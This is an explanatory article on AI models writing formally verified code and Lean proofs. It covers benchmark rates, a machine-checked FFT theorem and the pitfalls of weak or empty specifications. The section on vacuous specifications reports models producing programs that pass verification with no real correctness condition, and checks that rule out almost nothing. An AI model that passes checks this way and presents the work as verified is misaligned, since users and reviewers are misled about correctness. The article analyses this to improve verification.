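The central step of the proof is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here, the invariant is that continuing from the current pair leads to the expected answer. When `cur` reaches zero, no digits are left to move, so `res` must be the answer. The proof covers all roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit inputs, including those whose reversal is too large to store. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proof in about two minutes, in about 150 lines of Lean.

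### How often do models succeed at verified code?

Success rates have risen quickly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof. The models solved 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a task counted as solved if any model solved it, and the models could revise their work a fixed number of times after seeing the verifier's errors.

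By August 2026, a single model could do much better in Lean, though on a different benchmark, Verina. *P³* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 68.8% of Verina's 189 tasks, and 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together.

VeriContest, published in May 2026, has 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust and scores each part of the work separately. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original tests, had one try at each task:

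| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program | 92.2% |
| Write the specification | 48.3% |
| Prove that a given program meets a given specification | 14.0% |
| Do all three from a description in English | 5.3% |

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had completed the proof task for every problem. They translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. The model could not change a program or a theorem, and the checker rejected any proof with a gap or an extra assumption. The first official check accepted 944 of the proofs (71%), and no proof needed more than seven checks. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

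The model could also run Lean on drafts between the official checks, so the 71% is not a one-try rate like GPT-5.5's 14.0%. In a rerun closer to the original test, Opus 5.5 wrote Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 18 on the first try and 49 within ten tries. The published Verus proofs may have been in its training data, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. Feedback from the checker seems to matter as much for proofs as it does for data records.

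The researchers work for Asymptotic, which develops the verifier. Their affiliation matters less than usual because Lean's kernel can recheck the proofs without relying on the company or the model. By contrast, a Verus result comes from a solver, and nobody can check it outside Verus.

### A machine-checked theorem

The same arrangement works for mathematics. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N operations for N samples. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, about N times the square root of log N operations are enough, and that no method can do much better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's paper and its proof in Lean.

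A reader can learn what OpenAI proved from the short Lean statement, without following the whole argument. The statement defines one operation as a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the theorem is about the smallest number of operations needed to produce the transform exactly. Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the proof on a personal computer, which took about four hours, and found no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard ones. The blogger also replaced the square root in the theorem with a different power, and the checker rejected the altered version.

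The Lean proof establishes only the theorem as formally stated, and that statement's definition of cost leaves out memory access and data movement, which take up most of the time on real computers. For a million samples, the square root could reduce the number of operations by a factor of four or five at most, before constant factors. The Lean proof also leaves out the paper's result on multiplying polynomials. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of OpenAI's earlier mathematical results, quotes the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

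### When the specification is empty or wrong

For a program, the corresponding risk is that the specification doesn't match what the user wanted. A checker can't detect this, because it compares the program only with the specification. Here is a program in Dafny that should return the largest number in a list, adapted from an example by Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*:

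```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) { r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The line beginning with `ensures` is the postcondition. It refers to a rule called `MaxCorrect`, which, despite its name, requires only that the answer is not negative. Dafny therefore accepts the program, even though it always returns 0, including for the list 5, 3, 7.

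A specification can also be missing altogether. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using an earlier research team's prompts. On a set of simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those programs, the verifier had checked basic properties, such as that the program stops, but not whether the answer was right, so the 99.1% is not a rate of proven correctness. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either, and the model was following that pattern. Most of the programs did pass their tests.

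The researchers' own system required every accepted program to have a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may have come from the translation into Rust or from the tests, but weak specifications are a likely cause. A correct program can also have a weak specification. On the second benchmark, only 535 of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed their tests also passed all the checks on their specifications.

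Models can write conditions that look useful but rule out almost nothing. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tested older open-weight models by having them add checks inside correct programs. The largest model's checks scored 0.90 out of 1 for valid syntax, 0.63 for holding when the program ran correctly, and only 0.26 for rejecting faulty versions. A typical weak check is that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list.

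Careful review reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. In Wang and colleagues' test set, human review and proof attempts found 14 errors in specifications. Nine were the shared misunderstandings described earlier, in which the version that states the requirement and the version that runs on test cases contain the same mistake. Lean had accepted a proof in each case because the two versions agreed.

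The reviewer missed two errors that attempts at proofs exposed. One was in a condition of this form:

```
Written:        ∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B
Intended:       ∀ i, i < n → (A ↔ B)
Lean's reading: ∀ i, (i < n → A) ↔ B
```

The specification was meant to require that A and B agree for every i below n. As Lean parses it, the part in brackets is automatically true for every i from n upwards, so B must also be true for those i. No output could satisfy this specification.

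An impossible specification eventually comes to light, because nobody can prove that a program meets it. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to the error. Omitting a requirement has the same effect. *P³* notes that Verina and one of its other benchmarks set no explicit limits on running time, so programs that would take impractically long on large inputs can still pass.

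Test cases that include wrong answers can expose some weak specifications, because a good specification must accept the right output for each input and reject the wrong ones. For the list 5, 3, 7, `MaxCorrect` correctly accepts 7 but also accepts 0, which reveals the fault before anyone writes a proof. Experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed both such tests and the language-model judges used by Wang and colleagues, and confirmed 90. The other ten had errors only in the rules for which inputs are allowed.
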